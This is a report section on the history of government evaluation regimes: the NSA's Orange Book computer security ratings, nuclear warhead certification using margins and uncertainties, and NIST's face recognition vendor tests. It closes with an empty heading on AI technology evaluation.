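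By 1970 many people could use one computer at the same time, and the armed forces wanted to keep secrets on machines that staff without clearances also used. The Military Airlift Command, for example, mostly flew ordinary cargo and passengers but sometimes had to classify a mission. It wanted to plan both kinds of flight on the same mainframe. A Defense Department task force concluded that no existing technology could protect the secrets on such a system.

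The Defense Department first paid researchers to build secure systems. By 1976, funding had collapsed for the most ambitious project, a new version of the Multics operating system. Steve Walker, a department official, then helped change the strategy. Computer companies would build secure products for the general market, and the government would publish criteria and grade the products against them. This plan depended on companies finding enough customers.

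Officials considered placing the evaluations at the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes a 1980 proposal for a centre there, funded by the Defense and Commerce departments, that could work in the open and still handle classified matters when necessary. The Defense Department instead set up the centre at the NSA in 1981, and it became the National Computer Security Center. Some defence officials and contractors had opposed this choice because they expected the NSA to be slow and domineering.

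### The classes of the Orange Book

In August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The table shows the book's classes alongside Lipner's count of completed evaluations.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | Not listed |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from other users' accidents | 1 |
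| C2 | Individual logins and a record of security-related events | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, and access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy and a carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with mathematical analysis of the design | 4 |

The total is 76 evaluations in 15 years, but the number of different products is smaller because some companies had several versions rated.

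On a C2 system, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and the system records what each user does. The system must also clear storage before reusing it, so that a new file doesn't contain data from a deleted one. But C2 does not prevent a user with access to a secret report from sharing it with someone who has no clearance. At B1 and above, the system labels each file with its classification and each user with their clearance, and blocks such sharing even if the user wants to allow it. It also stops a program from copying secret data into a file with a lower label, in case the program is malicious.

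A1 required the same security functions as B3 but stronger evidence that they worked. Developers wrote a mathematical model of the security rules and a formal specification of the design, then used software to check that the specification satisfied the rules. They compared the specification with the actual system less formally, so even an A1 rating did not prove that the code was correct.

### From application to rating

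The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988), a guide for vendors, describes the procedure. A company first declared any foreign interests, then sent in a proposal describing itself, its product and the likely market. The NSA decided whether to accept the product based partly on how useful it would be to the government and partly on whether evaluators were available. If the product was accepted, the company signed a memorandum of understanding in which it agreed to give the evaluators the information they needed and the NSA agreed to protect the company's trade secrets.

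The evaluators began with design documents and did little hands-on work with the product. They estimated which class the product might reach, and a review board checked that they had applied the criteria consistently. Formal evaluation started only when the design was final, and the company could not develop that version further. The team then analysed the hardware, software and manuals, tested the security functions and, where the class required it, tried to break in.

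The final report was public, unlike the results of the NSA's present AI reviews. The centre also added the product to a public list, which the company could use in its advertising. It warned readers that testing could not guarantee that a product had no flaws and that a rating was not a general endorsement.

The government paid for the evaluations, while companies paid to prepare the evidence. The National Research Council thought companies should pay for both, because a government budget could not grow when more companies wanted evaluations. The centre also had trouble keeping skilled staff, and many of its evaluators were recent graduates with little experience of building complex systems. MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation, both FFRDCs, helped somewhat, but they also helped develop government systems, so a company might see them as competitors and hesitate to show them its designs.

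By October 1990 the centre had rated 20 systems, about three a year since the first ratings in 1984. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the 1991 report, describes one product that was still waiting for a rating, Sybase's Secure Server. Sybase, a software company, began developing the database in 1985, aiming for a B1 rating. An early version reached users in spring 1989, and the finished product went on sale in February 1990.

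The NSA could not yet rate the product because it was still reviewing its criteria for databases. The committee expected those criteria in late 1990 or early 1991, and an official opinion at least six months after that, and probably nine. The Air Force had already chosen the product for a system that the Military Airlift Command used to control flights worldwide. The command had asked twenty years earlier for a computer that could protect secrets, and it would use the product for about a year before seeing any evaluation result.

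Sybase's wait was unusual in that the criteria themselves were late, but other ratings also arrived after companies had replaced the product with a newer one. To reduce the delay, the NSA let companies with products in the lower classes train their own staff to certify that a new version was as secure as the rated one. A company that wanted a higher class still needed a complete evaluation.

Ratings also applied only to the exact configuration the evaluators had examined. As of the National Research Council's report, none of the rated computers included network software in the evaluated version. Many customers would connect their machines to a network, which formally cancelled the rating and added software nobody had checked.

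### Disputes over a published standard

The first surprise came in 1984, when the evaluators gave a C1 rating to RACF, IBM's security software for mainframes. Officials had used RACF as an example of a C2 product in earlier briefings and drafts. According to Lipner, discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to clear old data from storage, a step IBM's engineers thought would slow the system down too much. A competing product, ACF2, did clear old data and received C2 at about the same time.

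The wording of the standard caused harder disputes. C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files, but people disagreed about whether these included the channels through which two running programs exchange messages. They also disagreed about whether an operator with physical access to the mainframe needed to log in. The Orange Book's drafters had worked together for years and shared an understanding of its terms, but other people had to apply them. The final Orange Book also left out the examples of real systems that appeared in an early draft, so evaluators had no agreed cases for comparison.

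Evaluators and companies argued over such questions in an online forum that eventually held more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which was hard for a company to design a product around. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation in those classes. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own engineers did not use.

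The evaluators had a reasonable case, because they could not judge a system they did not understand and companies' existing documents were often incomplete or out of date. But the evaluators had the final say, and companies found the formal process for interpreting the standard opaque and one-sided.

### The cancelled VAX security kernel

The NSA had expected companies to begin with C2 and B1, then move to the higher classes as customers demanded them. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, attempted the highest class with a security kernel, a small core that controls all access to data. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes how the kernel divided one of the company's VAX computers into several virtual machines. An agency could use one for Secret work and another for Top Secret work, and the kernel would control what they shared.

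Digital designed the kernel to work with its standard operating systems and their applications, so customers could buy a highly secure computer without abandoning the software they already used. Digital nevertheless cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. No major vendor attempted another evaluation in the highest classes. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) revisited the design two decades later.

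Other companies had similar experiences. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and gave it to a security consultancy rather than continue to sell it. Multics earned a B2 rating in 1985, but by 1990 its owner was preparing to discontinue it.

Government buyers had done little to reward these efforts. The National Academies committee looked at 30 federal requests for bids from 1989. Only 13 required products to meet security standards from the NSA's centre or NIST, and five contained no security requirement. In another case, an Air Force purchasing office dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because it could not find any that complied. Companies had little reason to build rated products while agencies would buy unrated ones, and agencies could then cite the shortage as a reason to buy unrated ones.

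The failure was due partly to weak government demand and partly to strict access rules that were awkward to use. Someone who has opened a Secret message may want to copy a harmless sentence from it into an unclassified reply, but the system blocks the copy because it has no way to determine that the sentence is harmless. In a Navy experiment, a message system built on such rules proved almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the mathematical case that the system was secure. Commercial customers had even less use for controls based on military clearances.

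The NSA had more success with a secure telephone, the STU-III, which it developed with companies under contract. Five companies competed to design it and three brought products to market, less than three years after the contracts. The price of secure voice and data communication fell from more than $10,000 per unit to about $2,000, and in 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand of the telephones. A telephone is simpler than an operating system, and years of research had preceded the contracts. Still, the companies developing the STU-III had a committed customer, while a company seeking an A1 rating had to find its own customers.

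### "C2 by '92"

In July 1987, under the slogan "C2 by '92", a government committee ordered federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protections by 1992 on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information. Most companies responded by putting their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, so agencies got rated products without seeking them out. The NSA completed 35 evaluations in the ten years to 1993 and 41 in the next five, including 17 in 1994.

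Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in class B2 or above. Lipner considers the programme a failure at creating a rich supply of highly secure computers. He gives it more credit for basic protections such as individual logins, access controls and activity records, which became common, although he leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. He concludes that the harm outweighed the benefits, because the programme drew researchers and companies into work on documents and features that customers never used.

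### Commercial laboratories and the Common Criteria

The NSA evaluated only American companies' products. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote their own shared standard, and an American company that wanted to sell in Europe could face a second evaluation there. Governments then negotiated the Common Criteria, which by 1999 had replaced both standards. By 2014, 17 countries were conducting evaluations under it and another nine accepted the results.

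In 1997 the NSA and NIST formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), as GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes. Accredited commercial laboratories, paid by the companies that made the products, took over the evaluations. Government validators checked the laboratories' work before NIAP issued a certificate.

This increased the capacity for evaluations, because a laboratory could hire more evaluators when demand rose. NIAP officials said that evaluating a simpler product, such as a firewall, took four to six months and cost the company $100,000 to $170,000. Evaluating an operating system at a higher level of assurance took one to two years and cost $300,000 to $750,000.

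Delays continued. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), Daniel Kent of the network equipment maker Cisco says that certification and accreditation commonly took 10 to 18 months, by which time products could be obsolete. He thought six months should be enough. The government's part of the work had also become a bottleneck, and GAO warned that NIAP had lost validators, which could delay certificates however quickly the laboratories worked.

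Laboratories had a conflict of interest because they were paid by the companies whose products they evaluated. A laboratory may lose customers if it is stricter than its competitors, and it may face no consequences if it overlooks a weakness. To limit this pressure, the National Research Council had proposed in 1991 that companies pay a non-profit foundation to carry out the evaluations. Membership fees from computer users and manufacturers would support the foundation's permanent staff, making it easier to give a manufacturer bad news. The government chose competing laboratories instead and relied on accreditation and its own validators to keep them honest.

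Critics also doubted that the evaluations went deep enough to make products safer. GAO found that NIAP had no measurements showing that they did. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, told GCN (2007) that the scheme was sound and no worse than other inspections, but "not cost-effective". Lipner reports that once independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. That comparison may somewhat understate the evaluations' effect, because researchers and attackers concentrate on popular products, whose makers can often afford an evaluation.

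The programme's defenders answered that testing improved products. NIAP officials said that about 40% of the products had gained new or better security features during evaluation, and they blamed the commercial market more than the process for the time and cost. atsec (2006), one of the accredited laboratories, argued that evaluators could reduce the problems GAO had raised and that its own work already dealt with some of them. Both NIAP and atsec had an interest in the programme's survival. The 40% figure is still relevant, but a new security feature does not necessarily make a product harder to break into.

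The participating governments eventually accepted much of the criticism. They decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit, and switched to narrow lists of security features with a fixed test for each. In 2014 NIAP stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, the main work of the Orange Book programme, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

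## How the weapons laboratories certify warheads without exploding them

The United States carried out the last of its 1,030 explosive nuclear tests on 23 September 1992, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a 2026 report from Russia's state news agency. Since then, the scientists who certify American warheads have had to judge from indirect evidence whether weapons designed decades ago would still work, whereas the NSA's evaluators could run the computers they graded. Much of the Energy Department's reputation for assessing systems that nobody can test in full comes from this certification work.

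Three laboratories certify warheads for NNSA. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive packages, the parts of a warhead that release nuclear energy. Sandia is responsible for the non-nuclear parts and for making the whole warhead work with its missile or aircraft.

Strictly speaking, the laboratories certify a warhead only once. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), their directors establish that it meets its military requirements, can withstand the conditions it may encounter between storage and target, and is compatible with its delivery system. The certification lasts until the warhead is retired or decertified. Each year the laboratories assess whether every warhead type still meets its original standards, and officials often call this assessment certification too.

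### Evidence without explosions

The Energy Department set up its Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993 to make up for the end of explosive testing with a better understanding of how the weapons work. The programme's prospects were uncertain at first, according to *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review written for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. Some specialists thought the country would have to resume testing. Others wanted to rebuild each weapon exactly as the factories had first made it, but environmental and other obstacles made that impossible.

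The laboratories now combine several kinds of evidence. Each year staff choose weapons at random, take them apart, and test them in a laboratory or on flights with mock weapons. If they find a fault that might matter, they investigate its cause, how many weapons have it, and whether it affects performance. GAO reported in 2007 that limits at the Pantex Plant in Texas, which takes the weapons apart, had contributed to a backlog of these inspections.

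Other experiments reproduce parts of an explosion. Scientists can use conventional explosives to study how a weapon's materials move under extreme pressure, or run subcritical experiments, which use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told the Senate in May 2026 that the agency carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year.

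The laboratories combine these pieces in computer simulations, because no experiment short of an explosion can combine them. They check the simulations against the archive of explosive tests. The archive is large, but designers carried out the tests for many purposes, so only a few may concern a given function of a given weapon. The instruments mostly recorded overall results, such as the energy each stage released. Eardley and colleagues concluded that the archive could not support confident statistics on the nuclear parts, even if testing resumed. Sandia, however, can usually test enough full-scale non-nuclear components to calculate their failure rates.

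The laboratories have to keep gathering evidence partly because the plutonium core of a warhead, called a pit, changes with age. Most pits in the stockpile were at least 30 years old by 2024, and radioactive decay can affect how they perform, according to a second GAO report, also titled *Nuclear Weapons*. No explosive test used a pit as old as the oldest ones will eventually be. JASON (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, which differs between weapons. The group found that pits were "aging slowly" and that the changes did not call present performance into question. It also urged NNSA to speed up construction of Scorpius, a machine that will take X-ray images of subcritical experiments, as the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* reports.

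### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories needed a common way to decide when this evidence was good enough, so from 2001 they developed the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Goodwin and Juzaitis set it out as a shared framework for Livermore and Los Alamos in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Scientists list the events that must go right from the beginning of the explosion to the end. For each event, they estimate how far the weapon is from failure and how wrong that estimate might be.

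Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine. If the spark has enough energy, the fuel burns, and a stronger spark makes almost no difference. But a spark that is slightly too weak does not fire the cylinder. Engineers call this sudden drop in performance a "cliff" and the step the engine must pass a "gate".

An important gate in a two-stage nuclear weapon lies between the stages. The first stage, the primary, must release enough energy to set off the secondary. The margin is

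M = expected energy from the primary − minimum energy the secondary needs.

Both numbers are estimates. The primary may release up to U₁ less energy than expected, and the secondary may need up to U₂ more, so the total uncertainty is U = U₁ + U₂. If M is larger than U, meaning the ratio M/U is above 1, the weapon passes the gate even if both errors reach these limits.

In an example with invented numbers, scientists expect the primary to produce 100 units of energy and think the secondary needs 80, so M is 20. They believe the 100 could be 3 units too high and the 80 could be 2 units too low. A new experiment then shows that their simulation handles turbulence badly, so they double both uncertainties. After a later experiment, they double both again.

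| | U₁ | U₂ | U | M/U | Energy to spare in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 97 − 82 = 15 |
| After the first experiment | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 94 − 84 = 10 |
| After the second experiment | 12 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 88 − 88 = 0 |

The warhead and its margin are the same in all three rows, but by the last row the scientists can no longer be confident that the warhead would work. They can respond with research that reduces U or a design change that increases M. A design change may also increase U, because it makes the warhead less like the one exploded in a test.

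Los Alamos has used the method this way on the W88, a submarine missile warhead. Its designers wanted a large explosion from a light weapon, which left the primary with little margin. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, a chapter of a 2009 study that Congress requested, reports that the analysis led to two design changes expected to increase the margin and let the laboratory close an investigation that had been open for nine years.

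### Disputes about the uncertainty

Eardley and colleagues considered QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the possible failures they heard about, the ratio of margin to uncertainty was between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the responsible laboratory was redesigning that component. But managers, designers and statisticians disagreed about what the method was, and the laboratories had no formal process for finding every cliff. The reviewers also warned that uncertainty is harder to estimate than margin, and that establishing how reliable an uncertainty estimate is is harder still.

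In a blunter, informal review a year earlier, NNSA's own science council had found that the laboratories could not calculate, even in principle, the overall probability that a type of weapon would perform as designed. Laboratory managers replied, also informally, that the council had paid little attention to margins and had mistaken QMU for a form of statistics, which the test archive held too little data to support.

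Military planners need to know the probability that a warhead will work. Sandia calculates it by combining failure rates for the non-nuclear parts with a reliability figure for the nuclear package. Los Alamos or Livermore supports that figure with quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The final number can look purely statistical, although it depends partly on judgement.

*Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2009 study, gives the most detailed criticism of how the laboratories estimate U. The committee called the framework sound and valuable but found that the laboratories had concentrated on one source of error, uncertainty in a simulation's inputs. They varied the inputs and recorded how much the output changed, which does not show whether the simulation itself is wrong. Some physical processes were missing from the codes or only crudely represented,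 and even the best computers could not run the most detailed models accurately enough.

Where the laboratories did not understand the physics, they used four adjustable settings ("knobs") to make the simulations agree with past tests. A simulation tuned this way may match an old result only because two errors cancel, and then mislead scientists about a weapon that has aged. The committee saw no clear way to estimate how accurate a simulation would be for a new experiment without relying heavily on expert judgement.

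The laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values spread, or two. If M/U is 2 and the error in the margin follows a normal distribution, the chance of failing at the gate is about 1 in 44 when U is one standard deviation and about 1 in 32,000 when U is two. Nobody can compare ratios from two laboratories without knowing which definition each used. Extreme errors may also be more common than a normal distribution implies, which would make both chances higher.

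The laboratories answered that they meant U to cover the full range of possible values. They accepted that their estimates of that range were imprecise, so they wanted the ratio to be well above 1. This is a reasonable defence against moderate mistakes. In the example above, with a ratio of 4, the weapon would not fail at that gate even if the true uncertainty were three times the estimate. But a high ratio at every known gate does not protect against failure at a gate that nobody has identified.

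The source of the uncertainty matters as well as its size. Suppose an analysis gives a type of warhead a 90% chance of working. If the doubt comes from small differences in manufacture, about one warhead in ten will fail, and using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. If it comes from a poorly understood property of a material they all contain, either all the warheads work or none do, and the chance stays at 90% even if two are used. The committee wanted the laboratories to report these two kinds of uncertainty separately.

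It also found that the laboratories had applied QMU narrowly. In the 2007 assessment they explicitly reported QMU for only one performance measure per warhead, and a Sandia representative described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized". The laboratories agreed that they had much more work to do.

### The annual assessment

Because the estimates depend so much on judgement, the government has several groups examine them every year. In 2007 GAO found that one cycle took about 14 months. Technical staff first write a report on each type of weapon, covering the year's inspections, the expected energy release and its uncertainty, and any reason for an explosive test. NNSA tells them not to use these reports to argue for new facilities or upgrades.

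A "red team" then challenges the work. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires each laboratory's team to include experts from the other two laboratories. According to GAO, team members could interview employees without telling management, but they had no separate budget and could not run their own experiments.

The law also lets NNSA's administrator set up a stronger check by appointing a "dual validation team" from the design laboratory not responsible for a warhead. The team must have access to all inspection and explosive test data for the whole stockpile, make its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. Livermore's scientists could therefore calculate the margin of a Los Alamos warhead themselves, using different computer codes, instead of only checking Los Alamos's calculation for mistakes.

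The two laboratories compete for work, which makes these reviews more thorough because each has a reason to find weaknesses in the other's work. In 2006, for example, they were submitting competing designs for a replacement warhead. But they use the same test archive and answer to the same agency, so they could share a mistaken assumption. The National Academies committee still preferred review by another laboratory to a fully independent assessment, because it thought outsiders could examine the laboratories' approach but lacked the expertise to repeat the analysis.

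By 1 December, each laboratory director sends a personal assessment to the Energy Secretary and to a joint council of the Energy and Defense departments. The directors must say whether an explosive test is necessary and, if so, which test and why no other method would settle the question. They must also summarise the red team's findings, so that they cannot leave out awkward criticism.

The head of Strategic Command, which plans the use of these weapons, reports separately to the Defense Secretary. The commander relies on a group of specialists, mostly retired from the laboratories, the armed forces and defence companies, who question all the organisations involved at a week-long conference. The commander's report also covers what the military could do if a type of weapon proved defective.

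The two secretaries may add comments, but they must send these reports unchanged to the President by 1 February. The President must send them to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the laboratory directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by the end of March. The reports are classified, so the public normally learns only the conclusion. If a problem seemed to require an explosive test, officials would tell the President and Congress at once rather than wait for the next report.

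A member of Congress may still ask why anyone should trust the experts. Eardley and colleagues suggested counting how often explosive tests had surprised their designers. From informal conversations, they estimated about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%, and proposed that an outside historian make a proper count. They thought the figure probably overstated the risk for today's weapons, which scientists have studied more closely than earlier ones. They drew a comparison with NASA, which once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, when the actual rate was between one and two in a hundred.

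The assessment informs the President's decision about testing but does not settle it. In October 2025 Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests without making clear whether he meant explosions. Admiral Richard Correll, his nominee to lead Strategic Command, later endorsed the latest finding that no warhead test was needed, according to Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate that the laboratory directors and the commander of Strategic Command had again found the stockpile reliable. He added that the President might want an explosive test for "other reasons".

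### What the method needs

Quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) depends on a physical theory. Scientists know the basic laws that govern how a weapon's materials compress, heat and react, though they cannot yet calculate every step. This lets them work out how a small crack or a slightly older pit would affect the weapon, which they could not learn from a record of past successes.

The theory has gaps, so the laboratories also need to check it against past tests of complete weapons. The further a weapon departs from the tested ones, the less useful those results are. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without an explosion if its design were "close" enough to tested ones, but they still had to find a way to measure closeness. Designers of the proposed replacement warhead dealt with this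 by starting from tested designs and increasing the primary's energy to gain margin.

Scientists must also know where failure begins, because M is measured from that point. A few explosive tests came close enough to a cliff to help locate it. Simulations can also help, because their results often start to vary chaotically as a weapon approaches a cliff, but they are least reliable there.

Finally, the system's owner must show the assessor everything. A separate provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* calls for arrangements that give each laboratory "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review. Trade secrets were an obstacle for the NSA's computer evaluators, but they are not one here because the government owns the warheads, the test records and the laboratories. It can let Livermore examine every detail of a Los Alamos design without any company losing sales.

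## NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST can test face recognition software much more directly than the weapons laboratories can test a warhead. NIST gives the software two photographs and checks its answer against a record of whether they show the same person. Each test costs very little, so NIST can run millions of them.

Government testers held the first Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000 and further rounds in 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. NIST now tests continuously, so developers can submit software whenever it is ready. It has renamed this work the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

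### From sealed software to a public ranking

A developer first signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which does not allow anonymous participation. It then encrypts its software and sends it to NIST as a pre-compiled library, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. NIST promises to protect the software as a trade secret and use it only for the agreed test. The developer can withdraw until NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes the results under the developer's name, so the developer cannot see its score before deciding whether to make it public.

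According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), after receiving a developer's software, NIST checks that it gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's, measures its speed, runs the full test and publishes a report. If the software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST asks for a corrected version.

The sequestered test photographs come from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, which collected them for visas, immigration applications, border crossings and arrests. NIST therefore gets millions of realistic photographs without taking any itself.

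Several rules protect the secrecy of the data. The software may not learn from the photographs during the test or contact an outside server. If NIST detects an attempt to do either, it stops all of the organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Developers can submit new software only once every four months, partly because scores reveal a little about the hidden data. A company that could submit every day might make small changes and keep those that raised its score, even if they helped only on NIST's photographs.

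This procedure does not suit every product. NIST's 2019 study did not include Amazon, which sold face recognition to American police, because the company's cloud-based software did not work with the test, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

### Two kinds of error

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, T, the system decides that the photographs show the same person. It can make two kinds of mistake. A false match joins two different people, and a false non-match fails to recognise that two photographs show one person. The rates are

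false match rate = pairs of different people scoring T or more ÷ all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person scoring below T ÷ all pairs of the same person.

In an example with invented scores, a tester has ten pairs of photographs in which both photographs show the same person. These pairs score 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 81, 77, 72, 64 and 48. Ten pairs showing two different people score 70, 61, 52, 44, 39, 33, 28, 21, 15 and 8.

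| Threshold | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 75 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The software is the same in each row. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but turns away more legitimate users, and only better software or better photographs can reduce both errors at once. The system's owner chooses the threshold. On a phone, a false non-match usually means the user has to try again, whereas a false match lets a stranger in.

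Real systems need far lower false match rates than those in the example, often around one in a million. A tester needs about three million comparisons of different people without a false match to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. NIST can easily make that many comparisons, because photographs of 10,000 people form almost 50 million pairs. Pairs that share a photograph are not independent, so NIST needs somewhat more than three million.

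Searching a database is harder than comparing two photographs. Suppose police search for someone who is not among the million people in their database. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. This calculation treats a search as a million separate comparisons, but some algorithms search differently, so NIST tests one-to-many searches separately.

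### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph performed poorly on black women. Many people cited these results as evidence against face recognition, which neither study had tested. NIST therefore measured whether face recognition made more mistakes with some groups than others.

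In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Only the arrest photographs came with a record of race, so for the others the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

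NIST used the same threshold for everyone because real systems usually do. Many earlier studies had compared groups at equal false match rates, which requires a different threshold for each group and hides any difference in false matches.

False match rates differed most between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. In the high-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. American Indians had the highest false match rates in U.S. arrest photographs.

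How much a hundredfold difference in false match rates between groups matters depends on the use. For unlocking a phone, a rate of one in 100,000 for one group and one in ten million for another would rarely cause trouble for either group. But in a search of a million people from the same group, the lower rate would produce a false match about 10% of the time and the higher one almost every time.

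In one-to-many searches, some very accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that this calls claims of inherent bias into question. The results show that developers can avoid the problem. But most of the algorithms had some demographic difference, so a person being searched for is protected only if the police bought one of the better algorithms.

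The researchers did not investigate causes, but they suspected that training data mattered, because algorithms from Asian developers often did better on Asian faces. They also admitted that their programme had given developers the wrong incentive. NIST had supplied figures on demographic differences since 2017, but developers mainly wanted to reduce overall false non-matches, the measure on which they competed. For each one-to-one algorithm, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives the lowest and highest false match rates among demographic groups and the ratio between them, so buyers can compare developers on this as well.

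### The programme in 2026

By January 2025 the one-to-one ranking listed 451 developers, according to Neurotechnology, one of them. In December 2024 a Kazakh company, QazSmartVision.AI, ranked first, and the top five included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Biometric Update's *Keyless debuts on NIST biometric face verification evaluation*.

NIST has put its face and iris tests on hold for a system upgrade, according to an undated headline on Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* page. In June 2026 Patrick Grother, who led the 2019 study, still described the face benchmarks as regular, free and open to developers worldwide.

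Face recognition software has improved greatly. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave strong matches. He also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people. In 2026, algorithms could find it from a photograph of his face from the side. The remaining failures mostly involve very poor images, many years of ageing, children and injuries. Algorithms also have difficulty with twins.

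Demographic differences also remain. In one example in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to make a mistake. If most false alarms involved women from the same region, adjusting for this would still leave roughly a sixtyfold difference. In another example, the rate for East Asian women was no more than three times that for East European women.

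### Why developers and buyers use the tests

Face recognition is a narrow task in which two photographs either show the same person or do not, so NIST avoids most of the arguments over wording that troubled the NSA's computer evaluators. It also knows nearly all the correct answers from government identity records. A few records are wrong. If one person appears under two names, for example, a correct match counts as a mistake. These errors matter more as the software improves, because they make up a growing share of apparent failures.

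NIST can also repeat its tests easily. Once it has a set of labelled photographs, it can run each new algorithm on them automatically and add the result to the same table. A developer whose algorithm scores badly can submit a better one four months later. The NSA's evaluators could not automate their work this way.

NIST designed the tests to help government agencies and police decide where and how to use face recognition, so agencies wanted the results. An agency that runs a border crossing, for example, can use them to choose an algorithm that performs well on border photographs. Agencies also had a reason to supply photographs for the tests, because this made the results more relevant to their own purchases.

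Developers wanted a high ranking to show to customers. ROC (2025), an American company, advertised that it ranked among the most accurate developers in NIST's evaluation. Companies that advertise their results must state that NIST has not endorsed the product. Because NIST runs the tests itself and charges nothing, it has less reason to please developers than a licensed laboratory that they pay.

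### What a ranking does not settle

NIST tests algorithms rather than complete products. A customer also has to install cameras, choose a threshold and train staff. The 2019 study did not use surveillance video or images from the internet, and it could not test whether a badly placed camera would cut off the heads of tall people. False non-matches were more common with border photographs than with carefully taken portraits, so an algorithm's score on portraits can overstate its accuracy at a busy airport.

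Poor images can also cause false matches. In Grother's presentation, an algorithm gave a high score to extremely small images of two different people. A shop that raised its threshold after reading NIST's tables might therefore still accuse the wrong customer if its cameras' images were unlike any in the test. NIST advises owners to test their chosen algorithm on their own images.

NIST has tried to narrow this gap. Its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes tests on footage from outdoor settings, crowded places and cameras more than 300 metres away. The intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, helped pay for the tests.

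In many police investigations, software returns a fixed number of similar faces and an officer chooses among them. If the person being searched for is not in the database, the software still returns candidates, all of them wrong. Avoiding a misidentification then depends on the officer recognising this, and the 2019 study did not test officers.

NIST does not approve or ban products, so a developer with a poor score can continue to sell its software. Other agencies have to act on misuse. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches.

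### The AI Technology Evaluation

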